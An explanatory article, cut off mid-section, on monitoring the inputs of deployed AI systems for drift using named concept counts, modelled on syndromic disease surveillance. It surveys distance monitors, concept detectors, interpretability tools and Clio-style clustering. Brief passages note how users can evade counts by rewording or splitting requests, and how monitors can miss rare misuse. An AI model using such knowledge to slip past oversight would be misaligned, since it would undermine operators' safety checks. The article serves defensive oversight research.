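# Monitoring the inputs of deployed AI systems for drift with interpretable concept summaries

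## Input drift and the idea borrowed from disease surveillance

Input drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs a deployed AI system receives. For example, a company might release a chatbot in January, and by June different people might use it for different things, so that the mix of requests no longer resembles the one the company tested. Most such changes are harmless, but a few may matter for safety, such as a growing share of requests from people looking for ways around the chatbot's rules, or from people in distress who use it in place of a therapist.

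An operator can watch for input drift by counting how many inputs have each of a list of concepts. A concept is a property of an input that a person can name and check, such as "asks for legal advice". The operator draws up the list, and software judges which inputs have which concepts. The operator then compares each day's counts with a baseline, which is the level and variation to expect when nothing of interest has changed. A count that strays far enough from its baseline raises an alert, and someone looks into it. Health departments have run similar systems since the 1990s, counting medicine sales or emergency-room complaints instead of requests to an AI system.

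The case for monitoring deployed AI systems is that tests before release cannot reproduce real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, makes this case using three workshops and 87 papers. It lists drift detection among the open problems and describes the field's best practices, validated methods and even its common terminology as nascent. The unsettled terminology causes real problems in work on drift.

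### Input drift, label shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers describe drift in terms of an input, X, and its correct output, or label, Y. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y) is the distribution of correct outputs. P(Y|X) is the probability that each output is correct for a given input, which is in effect the rule that connects inputs to correct outputs.

Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs a system receives. Suppose a bank's chatbot, which used to receive questions about card fees, begins to receive many about missed mortgage payments. The mix of questions has changed, but each question still has the same right answer, so P(Y|X), the distribution of answers given an input, stays fixed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of change as covariate shift. Input drift is the wider term because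 it covers any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays the same. Suppose the bank's chatbot must either answer a message or pass it to the fraud team. During a wave of scams, the share of messages that belong with the fraud team rises from 1% to 4%, but the fraud reports themselves read much as before. Because P(X) is the sum of P(X|Y)P(Y) over all outputs, this shift also changes the distribution of inputs, and a count of messages matching "reports an unknown payment" would rise.

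Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same input now has a different right answer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked "Which team does Messi play for?" and may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, his newer club. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a shift in word meaning, in which a word that once signalled a negative opinion became slang for something good.

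Many authors call this last kind of change "concept drift", and Yang and colleagues list the phrase as a synonym for concept shift. The "concept" in that phrase is the relation between input and label, not a concept that a monitor counts. A jump in "asks for legal advice" is drift in P(X), so a reader who looks it up under "concept drift" will find work on a different problem. Expecting a monitor's concept counts to reveal concept drift is a worse mistake. Users could ask the Messi question as often after the transfer as before it, and every concept count would stay flat while the chatbot's answers went wrong.

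*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well models perform over time, notes that the kinds of drift tend to occur together in practice. For example, a new tax law changes the right answers to tax questions and also increases the number of tax questions people ask.

A clinical model trained for one task on one population can be expected to get worse as the patients change, so monitoring its inputs for drift is a reasonable substitute for monitoring its errors. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that this reasoning fails for general-purpose language models, because they were not trained for a particular task in a particular population and most clinical tasks probably already lie outside their training data. An overseer of such a model therefore needs a narrower target than any change in the inputs, namely safety-relevant shifts, which are changes in deployment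 that raise the chance of serious harm rather than only changing what is popular.

### Watching for outbreaks before anyone has a diagnosis

Public health faced a similar problem earlier. In 1993, more than 400,000 people in Milwaukee fell ill with a gut infection that officials eventually traced to *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite in the water supply. According to *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sales of over-the-counter diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. The reasoning was that the city might have prevented thousands of infections if someone had been monitoring these sales.

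New York City set up its first systems on this logic in 1995. Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues describe three of them in *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, all aimed at waterborne illness. One tracked diarrhoea in nursing homes, one the number of stool samples reaching laboratories, and one pharmacy sales. In 1998 the city added ambulance calls, about a million a year, which dispatchers already sorted into 52 types. The health department used four of those types (respiratory, difficulty breathing, sick, and sick child) to represent influenza-like illness, and tracked their combined daily share of all calls. England also started in 1998, with a small pilot that used calls to a telephone health line.

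The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already had plans for earlier detection before the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn. Kelly Henning, writing in the agency's bulletin MMWR (2004), credits the anthrax outbreak with speeding up adoption across the country. After the attacks, New York staff began recording emergency-room complaints by hand, and they moved to an electronic system in November 2001. By May 2003, health departments had started such systems at roughly 100 US sites, according to a CDC estimate reported in *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003).

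Syndromic surveillance is still used, though the fear that spread it has faded. *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes six national data feeds in England, which arrive daily and are used during heatwaves and mass gatherings as well as for tracking infections. In California, hospital data can reach health officials within 24 hours of a visit, and the California Department of Public Health's *What is Syndromic Surveillance?* lists opioid overdoses and wildfire smoke among the uses.

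Syndromic surveillance means monitoring early, non-specific health data for signs of an outbreak before doctors confirm any diagnosis. A syndrome here is a broad category of symptoms or complaints that several diseases could cause, and the usual categories are respiratory, gastrointestinal, rash, neurologic and sepsis. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* explains that the early systems were called "syndromic" because they mainly tracked complaints, symptoms and provisional diagnoses rather than laboratory-confirmed cases. Henning, in MMWR, calls the name imprecise, with some justification, since many of these programmes also track school absences and cough-medicine sales, which are not syndromes.

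### Why a coarse early signal can be worth having

People who fall ill in an outbreak typically feel unwell first, then stay home, then buy something at a pharmacy, then see a doctor with vague symptoms. The diagnosis and case report come only days later. Each step yields data, but data from earlier steps reveal less about the cause. Henning describes the aim as finding the outbreak *t* days sooner than reports of confirmed cases would. For *t*, Getsova and Rangelova (2026), in *Syndromic Surveillance*, found leads of two to fourteen days over laboratory reporting in many studies, though they call the evidence mixed and treat such figures as illustrative.

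A coarse signal can be useful without being as accurate as a precise test, because it only has to prompt someone to run that test sooner. Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues imagine an anthrax release that health officials could discover in two ways. In the first, patients with mild symptoms go home with diagnoses like "viral syndrome". The number of these diagnoses, which is the coarse signal, crosses a statistical threshold and prompts epidemiologists to take blood from several of the patients, and a culture shows anthrax within 18 hours. In the second, one patient deteriorates quickly and goes into hospital, where a routine blood culture shows anthrax just as fast.

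Whether a clinician or the count detects an outbreak first depends on the disease. If incubation periods vary a lot, a few people become severely ill early, and a clinician will probably notice it first. The count is more likely to be first if the disease has a long mild phase or if routine tests miss it.

Early warning also matters more in some outbreaks than in others. Issues in Science and Technology compares 90 people exposed at once to anthrax, which does not spread between people, with 24 people exposed to smallpox, who go on to infect 72 more about ten days later. In the anthrax case, everyone has been exposed before any alert, so the benefit depends on finding and treating them quickly. In the smallpox case, action as late as day ten could still prevent some or all of the second wave. An early signal is therefore useful when harm grows with delay, precise evidence is slow to arrive,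 and the burden of checking is small relative to the harm.

Precise evidence about harm from AI can take a long time to arrive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from media accounts, and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. This figure covers only one type of incident in one database, but with delays that long, an input monitor could detect a problem well before it is reported.

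### Four measures of a warning system

The standard vocabulary comes from Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, which the CDC published in May 2004.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real outbreaks that the system detects. To measure it, an evaluator needs a second, better source that reveals the outbreaks the system missed. The absence of alerts is reassuring only if the system has proved sensitive to outbreaks of the kind and size in question.

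A *false alarm* is an alert raised when no change of the kind being watched for has occurred. For example, if a system built to detect bioterrorism raises an alert at the start of flu season, that alert is a false alarm even though the rise in illness is real. Similarly, an AI monitor built to detect safety-relevant shifts will raise false alarms when school holidays or hit films change the inputs.

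*Timeliness* is the time from exposure to the start of an intervention. The framework divides it into steps, including symptom onset, the visit or purchase, data capture and transfer, running the algorithm, the alert and the decision to investigate. Detection delay, the time from a real change to the alert, is only part of this total, so a fast algorithm doesn't help if nobody reads the alert for a week.

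*Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. People regularly confuse it with the false-alarm rate, and the two can look wildly different. Let *s* be the chance of an alert on a day when an outbreak is under way, *f* the chance of an alert on a day when none is, and π the proportion of days with an outbreak. Then

positive predictive value = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)).

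Suppose a system catches 90% of outbreak days and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. If outbreaks occupy one day in 10,000, its positive predictive value is about 8%, so eleven in twelve alerts are false. If outbreaks were ten times as common, the same system's predictive value would be 47%. This is why Buehler and colleagues wrote in the 2004 framework that predictive value for terrorism would stay near zero as long as terrorism remained extremely unlikely. Issues in Science and Technology calculates that with one such system in each of about 3,000 US counties, three counties a day would have a false alarm.

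A monitor with low predictive value can still be useful. Checking an alert is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* is the harm that acting early on a real alert would avert, and *C* is the effort of checking, measured on the same scale as *H*. When *p* is 8%, *H* must be more than about twelve times *C*. An epidemic easily meets this condition, but it is harder to meet for a team that has already investigated forty false alerts in a month.

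The measures trade off against one another. A lower alert threshold catches more outbreaks sooner but raises more false alarms. Waiting for a week of data instead of a day's reduces false alarms but delays detection by most of a week. Unlike a change in threshold, better data or a better algorithm can improve one measure without worsening another.

### How the two practices correspond

New York's emergency-room system, described by Heffernan and colleagues, is the clearest template. Each day hospitals sent the health department a file of the previous day's visits, with each patient's age, sex, home postcode and free-text complaint. A program searched the complaints for key strings and assigned syndromes. Statistical tests then flagged unusual clusters. When a cluster appeared, staff read its complaints the same day, telephoned the emergency rooms concerned and, if necessary, began a field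 investigation.

| Disease surveillance | Monitoring of AI inputs |
|---|---|
| A patient's visit | An input, such as a message or conversation |
| Syndrome assigned from the complaint | Concept assigned from the text |
| Daily visits for a syndrome | Concept count |
| Outbreak | Safety-relevant shift |
| Field investigation | Review by people of the inputs behind the alert |
| Laboratory culture | No equivalent |

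Abraham and colleagues also borrow from public health, using its methods to sort types of AI incident into six phases, from no evidenced occurrence to rare and mitigated. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) likens tools that track a model's performance to disease surveillance that tracks incidence. The first work concerns incidents and the second performance, both of which come after a model receives its inputs.

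The AI operator can get its data faster than the health department. The chatbot's servers hold each message from the moment it arrives, so the operator largely avoids the wait for people to seek care and for hospitals to send files.

The analogy with disease surveillance is weak when users try to avoid detection. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or move to another service after learning what the operator counts. Disease surveillance is different because a patient with a fever has no reason to hide it from the triage nurse, and bacteria can't learn what is being counted.

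The other large gap, the empty cell in the table, is that no laboratory test can confirm a safety-relevant shift. Of the eleven people who developed inhalational anthrax in 2001, seven had a presumptive diagnosis within 24 hours of a culture taken on admission to hospital, according to the 2003 article by Buehler and colleagues. A reviewer can confirm that 300 conversations ask about a certain toxin and still not know whether the askers are students, novelists or poisoners. Disease surveillance also relies on judgment, since the CDC framework treats the confirmation of an *outbreak*, as opposed to a case, as a judgment that depends on severity, past experience and the available remedies. Smith and colleagues recall that English health officials also had to win over colleagues who thought surveillance without microbiological confirmation was of little use, but those officials could later compare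 their counts with laboratory results. Abraham and colleagues found a comparable benchmark for self-driving cars in the collision reports that California law requires, and they describe such benchmarks as rare.

Disease surveillance and AI monitoring also differ in the size of the events they need to detect. Syndromic surveillance for terrorism is not meant to find single cases, because the early symptoms are too common. In AI monitoring, the whole event might be one conversation with one user.

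### The argument for early warning

The case for monitoring concept counts as an early-warning system rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Harmful changes leave a trace in the inputs before or while the harm occurs.
2. The trace shows at the level of concepts.
3. An overseer can tell the trace from noise in time.
4. Someone can act on the alert.

The first premise corresponds to the Milwaukee pharmacy sales, which could be recorded before officials knew people were ill. For AI, it requires that the danger come at least partly through what users or other systems send. If a model began to behave badly on the same requests as before, its inputs would show no change.

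The second premise matters because a trace can exist and still fall between categories. Four of the 2001 anthrax patients saw a doctor early and went home with three different diagnoses among them. A monitor that sorted them into three syndromes would have had a smaller cluster to detect. The same could happen with a new form of misuse that is missing from the list of concepts or spread thinly over several of them.

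The third premise is statistical and contains two conflicting demands. Almost any lasting change will eventually stand out from ordinary variation, but the overseer needs to detect it while there is still harm to prevent, and without so many false alarms that people stop reading them.

As for the fourth, suppose a hospital expects 50 patients with flu-like illness and sees 55. Nobody can tell which five are the excess, so an investigator has to consider all 55, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An operator whose count of some worrying request has risen by a tenth is in the same position. The operator will then need the authority to act on evidence that falls well short of proof, whether by tightening a filter, withdrawing a feature or closing accounts.

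## How inputs are turned into counts of concepts

Each input gets a yes-or-no judgment for each concept. A concept's count is the number of yes judgments, and its share is that count divided by the number of inputs. The hard parts are choosing the concepts and making the judgments, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do these two things.

New York's emergency-room program could rely on key strings because triage notes are short and all about illness. But chatbot users write about anything, sometimes at length, and someone who wants legal advice may never use the word "legal".

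Some commercial monitors measure only how far the inputs as a whole have moved, without identifying concepts. Their users' experience is a good argument for using named concepts.

### Monitors that measure distance alone

These monitors rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes an embedding monitor that runs on the platform of Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software and employs most of the paper's authors.

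The monitor first embeds a baseline set of texts and sorts them into clusters with *k*-means, a standard algorithm that places *k* centre points and assigns each text to the nearest. It records the share of texts in each cluster. When new texts arrive, it assigns each one to the nearest of the old centre points and records the new shares. It then reduces the two sets of shares to one number, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p*ᵢ is the old share of cluster *i*, *q*ᵢ the new share and *m*ᵢ the average of the two, then

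divergence = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as they become more different. In tests on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, Gupta and colleagues found that adding clusters made the monitor more sensitive, but the gains shrank somewhere between six and ten clusters.

One customer, an online design platform, used the monitor on its users' search queries. The baseline was 500,000 queries, and the monitor then processed 1.3 million more over two and a half months, computing one divergence a day. In the fifth week the divergence jumped and stayed high. The alert contained only this increase, so someone had to open the cluster shares, find the one cluster responsible for most of the change, and read its queries, which were gibberish or in languages other than English. Further investigation showed that the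 platform had changed how its own software handled such queries that week, so the users may not have changed their behaviour.

The investigation would have started several steps further along if the monitor's list of concepts had included "is not in English". Gupta and colleagues report that users asked for an explanation of what each cluster meant. The company added sample texts and a list of each cluster's most distinctive words.

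This monitor already tracks each cluster's share of the inputs, but the clusters have no names and it can't add new ones. It assigns inputs about a topic that was absent from the baseline period to the nearest existing clusters. If those inputs are spread across the clusters in roughly their existing proportions, the divergence will hardly change.

Newer distance monitors are faster and more accurate, but they have much the same gap. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, fit a multivariate normal distribution to the embeddings of past data, fit another to each new window of data, and measure the distance between them. Their system, DriftLens, beat earlier detectors in 15 of 17 test cases and needs at most 0.2 seconds. (Despite the title, what it detects is input drift. The authors point out that without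 correct labels, a change in P(X) is the only kind of drift a detector can consider.)

DriftLens offers some explanation of the drift. It repeats the comparison for each label the monitored classifier predicts, so an operator can tell which label the drift affects most, and it picks out representative inputs. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed set of labels, so its operator would have only the representative inputs, and someone would still have to read them and work out what they have in common.

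### Counting from a fixed list

The most direct way to get named concepts is to choose the names in advance. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) did this for images in *Failing Conceptually*. They believed their method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, was the first shift detector that could explain what had shifted. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier in two parts. The first part predicts named concepts, such as shape and size, from the image, and the second predicts the final label from those concepts alone.

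For drift detection only the first part matters. The detector runs it on a set of baseline images and a set of new ones, then applies a statistical test to each concept separately to check whether its values have the same distribution in both sets. If any concept fails the test, the detector reports a shift. To rank the concepts it computes a concept shift score. With *k* concepts and a test statistic *t*ᵢ for each, the score of concept *i* is

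*t*ᵢ / (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ),

which is that concept's portion of all the movement. (Despite its name, the score measures input drift and not concept shift.)

The tests used two collections of computer-generated pictures. One consists of small black-and-white images of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position. Wijaya and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to name the shape, then altered the test images and compared their concept detector with one that uses only the classifier's outputs. When they changed the size of the shapes, the detector that used the classifier's yes-or-no outputs missed the change at every sample size, up to 10,000 images. A version that used the classifier's probabilities caught it only sometimes, and only with large samples. Telling hearts from squares doesn't require much information about size, so the classifier may not retain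 it. The concept detector caught these shifts and gave "scale" the highest score. When the researchers moved the shapes instead, the two position concepts scored highest.

These results are encouraging, but the problem was very easy. The program that drew each picture also recorded the true value of every concept, so the researchers had perfect labels to train on and a complete list of everything that could vary. Nobody has such a list for requests to a chatbot. Even with these advantages, the network predicted rotation correctly only 52% of the time, though it had 40 angles to choose from.

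To apply the same idea to text, an operator no longer needs to train a concept predictor, because a general language model can judge, for example, whether a message asks for legal advice. Suppose a chatbot operator lists four concepts: asks for legal advice, asks for help with code, asks for a piece of writing, and expresses distress. The following ten prompts arrive from ten different accounts.

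| | Prompt | Listed concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My landlord kept my deposit. Can I sue? | Legal advice |
| 2 | This Python loop never ends. Fix it. | Code |
| 3 | Write a birthday poem for my aunt. | Writing |
| 4 | How do I contest a speeding ticket? | Legal advice |
| 5 | I can't sleep and nobody would miss me. | Distress |
| 6 | Put this menu into Spanish. | None |
| 7 | Write a five-star earbud review from a busy mother. | Writing |
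| 8 | Write a glowing earbud review in a student's voice. | Writing |
| 9 | Write a retired teacher's rave about new earbuds. | Writing |
| 10 | Why does my SQL query return duplicates? | Code |

The concept counts are two for legal advice, two for code, four for writing and one for distress. Suppose the baseline shares are 20%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and treat them as exact. In a batch of *n* prompts, a simple chi-squared statistic for a concept with count *N* and baseline share *p* is

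(*N* − *np*)² / (*np*(1 − *p*)).

Legal advice and distress match their baselines, so their statistics are zero. Code has one prompt fewer than expected, which gives 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Writing has two more than expected, which gives 4/1.6, or 2.5. The concept shift score for writing is therefore 2.5/2.98, or 84%.

Despite the score of 84%, the shift in writing is not statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a single concept needs a statistic of 3.84 to count as shifted, and writing's is only 2.5 (the test is also crude for a batch this small). If a batch of 100 prompts had the same shares, the statistic for writing would be 25, far above the threshold, but the concept shift score would still be 84%. The score ranks concepts by how much of the movement each accounts for, so an operator needs the tests to judge whether the movement is large, or even real.

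The list worked well for prompt 5, which came from a person in distress. The prompt added one to the count under a heading that an overseer would take seriously, and that count would rise with the number of such people. But three of the ten prompts ask for fake reviews of the same product, and the list has no heading for that. They appear only as a rise in requests for writing, which the operator might attribute to birthdays.

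### Reading concepts off a model's internals

A handwritten list includes only the concepts the operator has thought of. Another approach is to look inside a neural network, which has already learned to distinguish many things during training. This approach starts with the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A single activation usually contributes to several unrelated concepts, so counting how often it occurs doesn't reliably measure how often any one concept appears.

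A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents those activations using a few active features out of many. Its encoder converts the activations into a long list of feature values, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. In the top-*k* design, the encoder keeps the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Because the decoder receives so few nonzero values, training tends to produce features that each correspond to something specific.

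Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of two image classifiers to detect whether a single image comes from a different distribution than the training data. For each class of image, they stored the average pattern of active features. They scored each new image by how closely its pattern resembled the average for its predicted class, and a low score marked the image as foreign. On one classifier, a vision transformer, a randomly chosen normal image scored higher than a randomly chosen foreign one 92.4% of the time, averaged over eight collections of images with unfamiliar content, compared with 89.4% for the best rival method. On the other classifier, an older design, the lead was only 0.3 percentage points.

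The features have no names, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 to label them. For each feature, they collected the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and asked the model to describe what the images had in common. Labels include "white and brown dogs" and "vibrant yellow and orange colors". To get concept counts, an operator would also need to count the images in each day's batch that activate each feature, which the paper does not do. The resulting report would be long, because the vision-transformer autoencoders had 2,048 features and kept either 128 or 384 of them active for every image, so a single image would add to more than a hundred counts.

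Karmacharya and colleagues found a more serious problem when they checked the labels. They took 200 normal images and two sets of 200 shifted images, and asked a model whether the concepts each image activated applied to it. The labels fitted the normal images better than either shifted set, and the gap was widest in the later layers, where the concepts are most abstract. Labels are based on what a feature responds to in familiar data, so they are least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs that a drift monitor is meant to describe. The study covers only images, which Karmacharya and colleagues list as its main limitation. It is not known whether labels degrade in the same way on text, but nothing in the labelling procedure suggests that they wouldn't.

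Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, used a different method to get names. CLIP is a model that learned from captioned images to place pictures and text in one shared space, so that a photo of a butterfly lies near the word "butterfly". Bu and Gandelsman split the output of the part of CLIP that processes images into contributions from many small parts, each pairing one neuron with one attention head (a component that weighs different regions of the image). Each contribution also lies in the shared space, so it can be compared directly with words.

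They tried this on car photographs sorted by the year of the car. For the concept "yellow", they picked the five parts of the model whose contributions were closest to the word and measured how much of the model's output those parts supplied for each image. They compared each year's average with the true proportion of yellow cars that year. The correlation was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

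So the internals of a model that nobody built for monitoring can track a named concept over time. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two concepts in one collection of photographs, and a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The measure is also the strength of a response rather than a count, so it could rise because more cars are yellow or because the same number of cars are a brighter yellow. The parts also still mix concepts. One that responds mainly to butterflies on clothing also responds strongly to some images that don't fit, and its closest word is just "butterfly".

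A single pass through the model yields tens of thousands of these measurements for each image. An operator who stores them can think of a new concept in June and check how its measurements have changed since January. With a fixed list, the operator would have to judge all the old inputs again, which is possible only if they were kept.

### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have been developing a way to turn activations into words without a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, gives part of the motivation: tools such as sparse autoencoders have been informative, but their output is complex and still needs to be interpreted.

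*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models that are trained together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The researchers still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested, and that the descriptions included facts about the user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from context.

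Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their main purpose is to catch problems in a model's thinking that it never writes out, which Lindsey considers more urgent because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. This differs from monitoring input drift, since a model can go wrong on ordinary inputs.

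Free-text descriptions of activations are also awkward for monitoring input drift. They are easy to read, but they can't be counted until those describing the same concept are grouped. For example, "The user seems to be a nurse" and "someone working a hospital shift" should go into the same count.

### Asking questions and clustering the answers

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, addresses that problem by turning conversations into short free-text answers and then sorting the answers into groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) built it to learn how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Its five steps are easiest to follow with the ten invented prompts above.

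The first step extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. For prompt 8, the answer might be "write a positive review of earbuds from a student's point of view".

In the second step, Clio embeds the answers and clusters them with *k*-means. The Fiddler monitor uses the same method, but it embeds the user's own text rather than a statement of what the user wanted. In Clio, two requests for the same thing should therefore have similar embeddings, even if one is a single line in Japanese and the other is six pages of English.

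In the third step, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, leaving out private details. With four clusters, the ten prompts might come out like this:

| Cluster title | Prompts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Handle disputes over deposits and fines | 1, 4 | 2 |
| Debug code and database queries | 2, 10 | 2 |
| Write positive earbud reviews as different customers | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
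| Help with personal and everyday tasks | 3, 5, 6 | 3 |

The fourth step groups the clusters into a hierarchy, since a real run can produce thousands of them. The earbud reviews might go under "Marketing content", alongside slogans and product descriptions. In the fifth step, analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the clusters by size, growth rate or other facets.

Clustering gave the fake reviews a name that nobody had to think of in advance, but it made the distressed message hard to find. *K*-means assigns every input to a cluster, and it grouped prompt 5 with a poem and a menu under a harmless-sounding title. The fixed list made the opposite mistake, catching the distress but missing the fake reviews. In a real run, a large number of distressed messages would probably form their own cluster, but a handful might not, and Clio's privacy rules remove the smallest clusters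 from ordinary runs. Tamkin and colleagues state that the method is not useful for rare behaviour such as a single case of extreme misuse.

The Clio paper tests its pipeline on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics were known in advance. A model generated them by starting with broad categories, dividing those into narrower ones, and writing chats for each. Clio then grouped the chats into clusters from the bottom up and assigned them to broad categories. It got 94% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that Clio can recover broad topics. It is weaker evidence about the narrow clusters, where something like the earbud reviews would appear. Chats that a model wrote to fit a category are also likely to be tidier than what real people type.

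Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. At that rate, processing a million conversations a day would cost an operator under $500 a day.

Clio's designers built it for exploration, and using it to monitor drift takes some adaptation. If the operator reruns the clustering from scratch every week, *k*-means will draw slightly different boundaries each time, so a cluster may grow simply because its boundaries moved. The Clio paper also notes that several clusters can describe the same behaviour. A real increase spread over four near-duplicate clusters will look like four small increases. An operator could fix the cluster centres, as the Fiddler monitor does, but then new topics would again have to go into old clusters.

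The Clio paper contains another solution, though the authors used it for a different purpose. To find out how use varies between languages, they clustered all the conversations together and then computed, for each cluster,

share of the cluster's conversations in Japanese / share of all conversations in Japanese.

Topics such as elder care scored well above one. The same ratio measures drift when "from this week" replaces "in Japanese". Because a single run clusters both weeks, they share the same cluster boundaries, and a new topic can have its own cluster.

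Set questions and clustering also work well together. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics and voting, then clustered only those. The first step checked for a single concept chosen in advance, and the second showed what kinds of conversations fell under it.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports figures that closely resemble concept counts, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or five conversations if the percentages refer to the whole sample. A method that works well for the largest of these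 categories may have very few conversations to work with in the smallest.

So far the companies have mostly chosen the questions, and that choice determines what anyone can learn from the answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses from AI laboratories often answer the laboratory's own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. In principle, an outside overseer could have a concept counted the same way without seeing any conversations.

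### Describing how two sets differ

All the methods so far define concepts or clusters first, then check them for drift. An operator can also compare the inputs first and find the concepts from the differences. The operator gives a language model a sample of inputs from the baseline period and a sample from this week, and asks what is true of the second more often than the first. The model might suggest "asks for a customer review", "mentions headphones" and "is more polite".

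These suggestions are only guesses, because the model has read a small sample and will readily find patterns in noise. The operator therefore tests each one on fresh samples from both periods, since a suggestion will usually fit the inputs it was drawn from. A model judges whether the concept applies to each input, without being told which period the input came from, and the operator compares the two shares. The operator would keep "asks for a customer review" if it held for 6% of this week's inputs and 1% of the baseline's, but drop "is more polite" if it held equally often for both. Each concept that is kept has a count for each period, and the operator can add it to the fixed list.

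The distinctive words that Fiddler attached to its clusters are a primitive version of this. *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, by Basci, Greco and colleagues, describes a more structured version for images, which uses logical rules instead of sentences. They trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs, after removing every man with earrings from the training data. When they fed it pictures of men with earrings, its accuracy fell from 98% to 89%. To explain the drop, they built a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept, and marked a 1 wherever the image contained the concept. A rule-finding algorithm then searched the table for rules that separated the drifted images from the others. One rule picked out people who wore earrings, wore no lipstick and had a beard.

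Summing the columns of that table gives concept counts, but unlike the rule, the counts don't show which concepts occur together. Earrings and beards were each familiar to the classifier, and only the combination was new. If the number of women with earrings had fallen by as much as the number of bearded people with earrings rose, the count for earrings would have stayed flat despite the drift. Similarly, in text, questions about medicine doses are routine, and so are messages from people who say they are fifteen, but an overseer might care only about messages that combine the two. A fixed list of concepts can include such a combination, but someone has to think of it, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the list's length.

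Basci and colleagues had an easier task than an operator monitoring a deployed system would. They assumed that a detector had already found the drift and picked out the images responsible, and the rules above come from the case where the concept labels are correct. An operator with two weeks of mixed traffic doesn't know which inputs are responsible for any drift. If the new behaviour makes up one input in a thousand, a sample of 200 will contain no example of it 82% of the time, and a language model given such a sample can't describe the behaviour. For a change that small, a list that includes the right concept does far better, because every input is checked against it.

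Describing differences works best when a large change has clearly happened but nobody knows what it is, as happens when a distance monitor detects drift. On the design platform, comparing queries from the fourth and fifth weeks would probably have produced the description "is not in English" within minutes. Someone would still have had to find out that the platform's own software had caused the change.

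## Errors and privacy limits in concept counts

A concept count depends on the inputs, the sample the operator draws from them, the wording of the question asked about each input, and the labeller, which is the model that answers the question. A new sample, wording or labeller can change the count even when users behave as before. On a chart, this false drift looks the same as real drift, which comes from a change in what users send.

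### Why rare concepts are the hardest to count

Labellers make mistakes even when nothing about the method changes. Let θ be the true share of inputs that have a concept, *r* the chance that the labeller answers yes when the concept is present, and *f* the chance that it answers yes when the concept is absent. The standard relation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, is

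measured share = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

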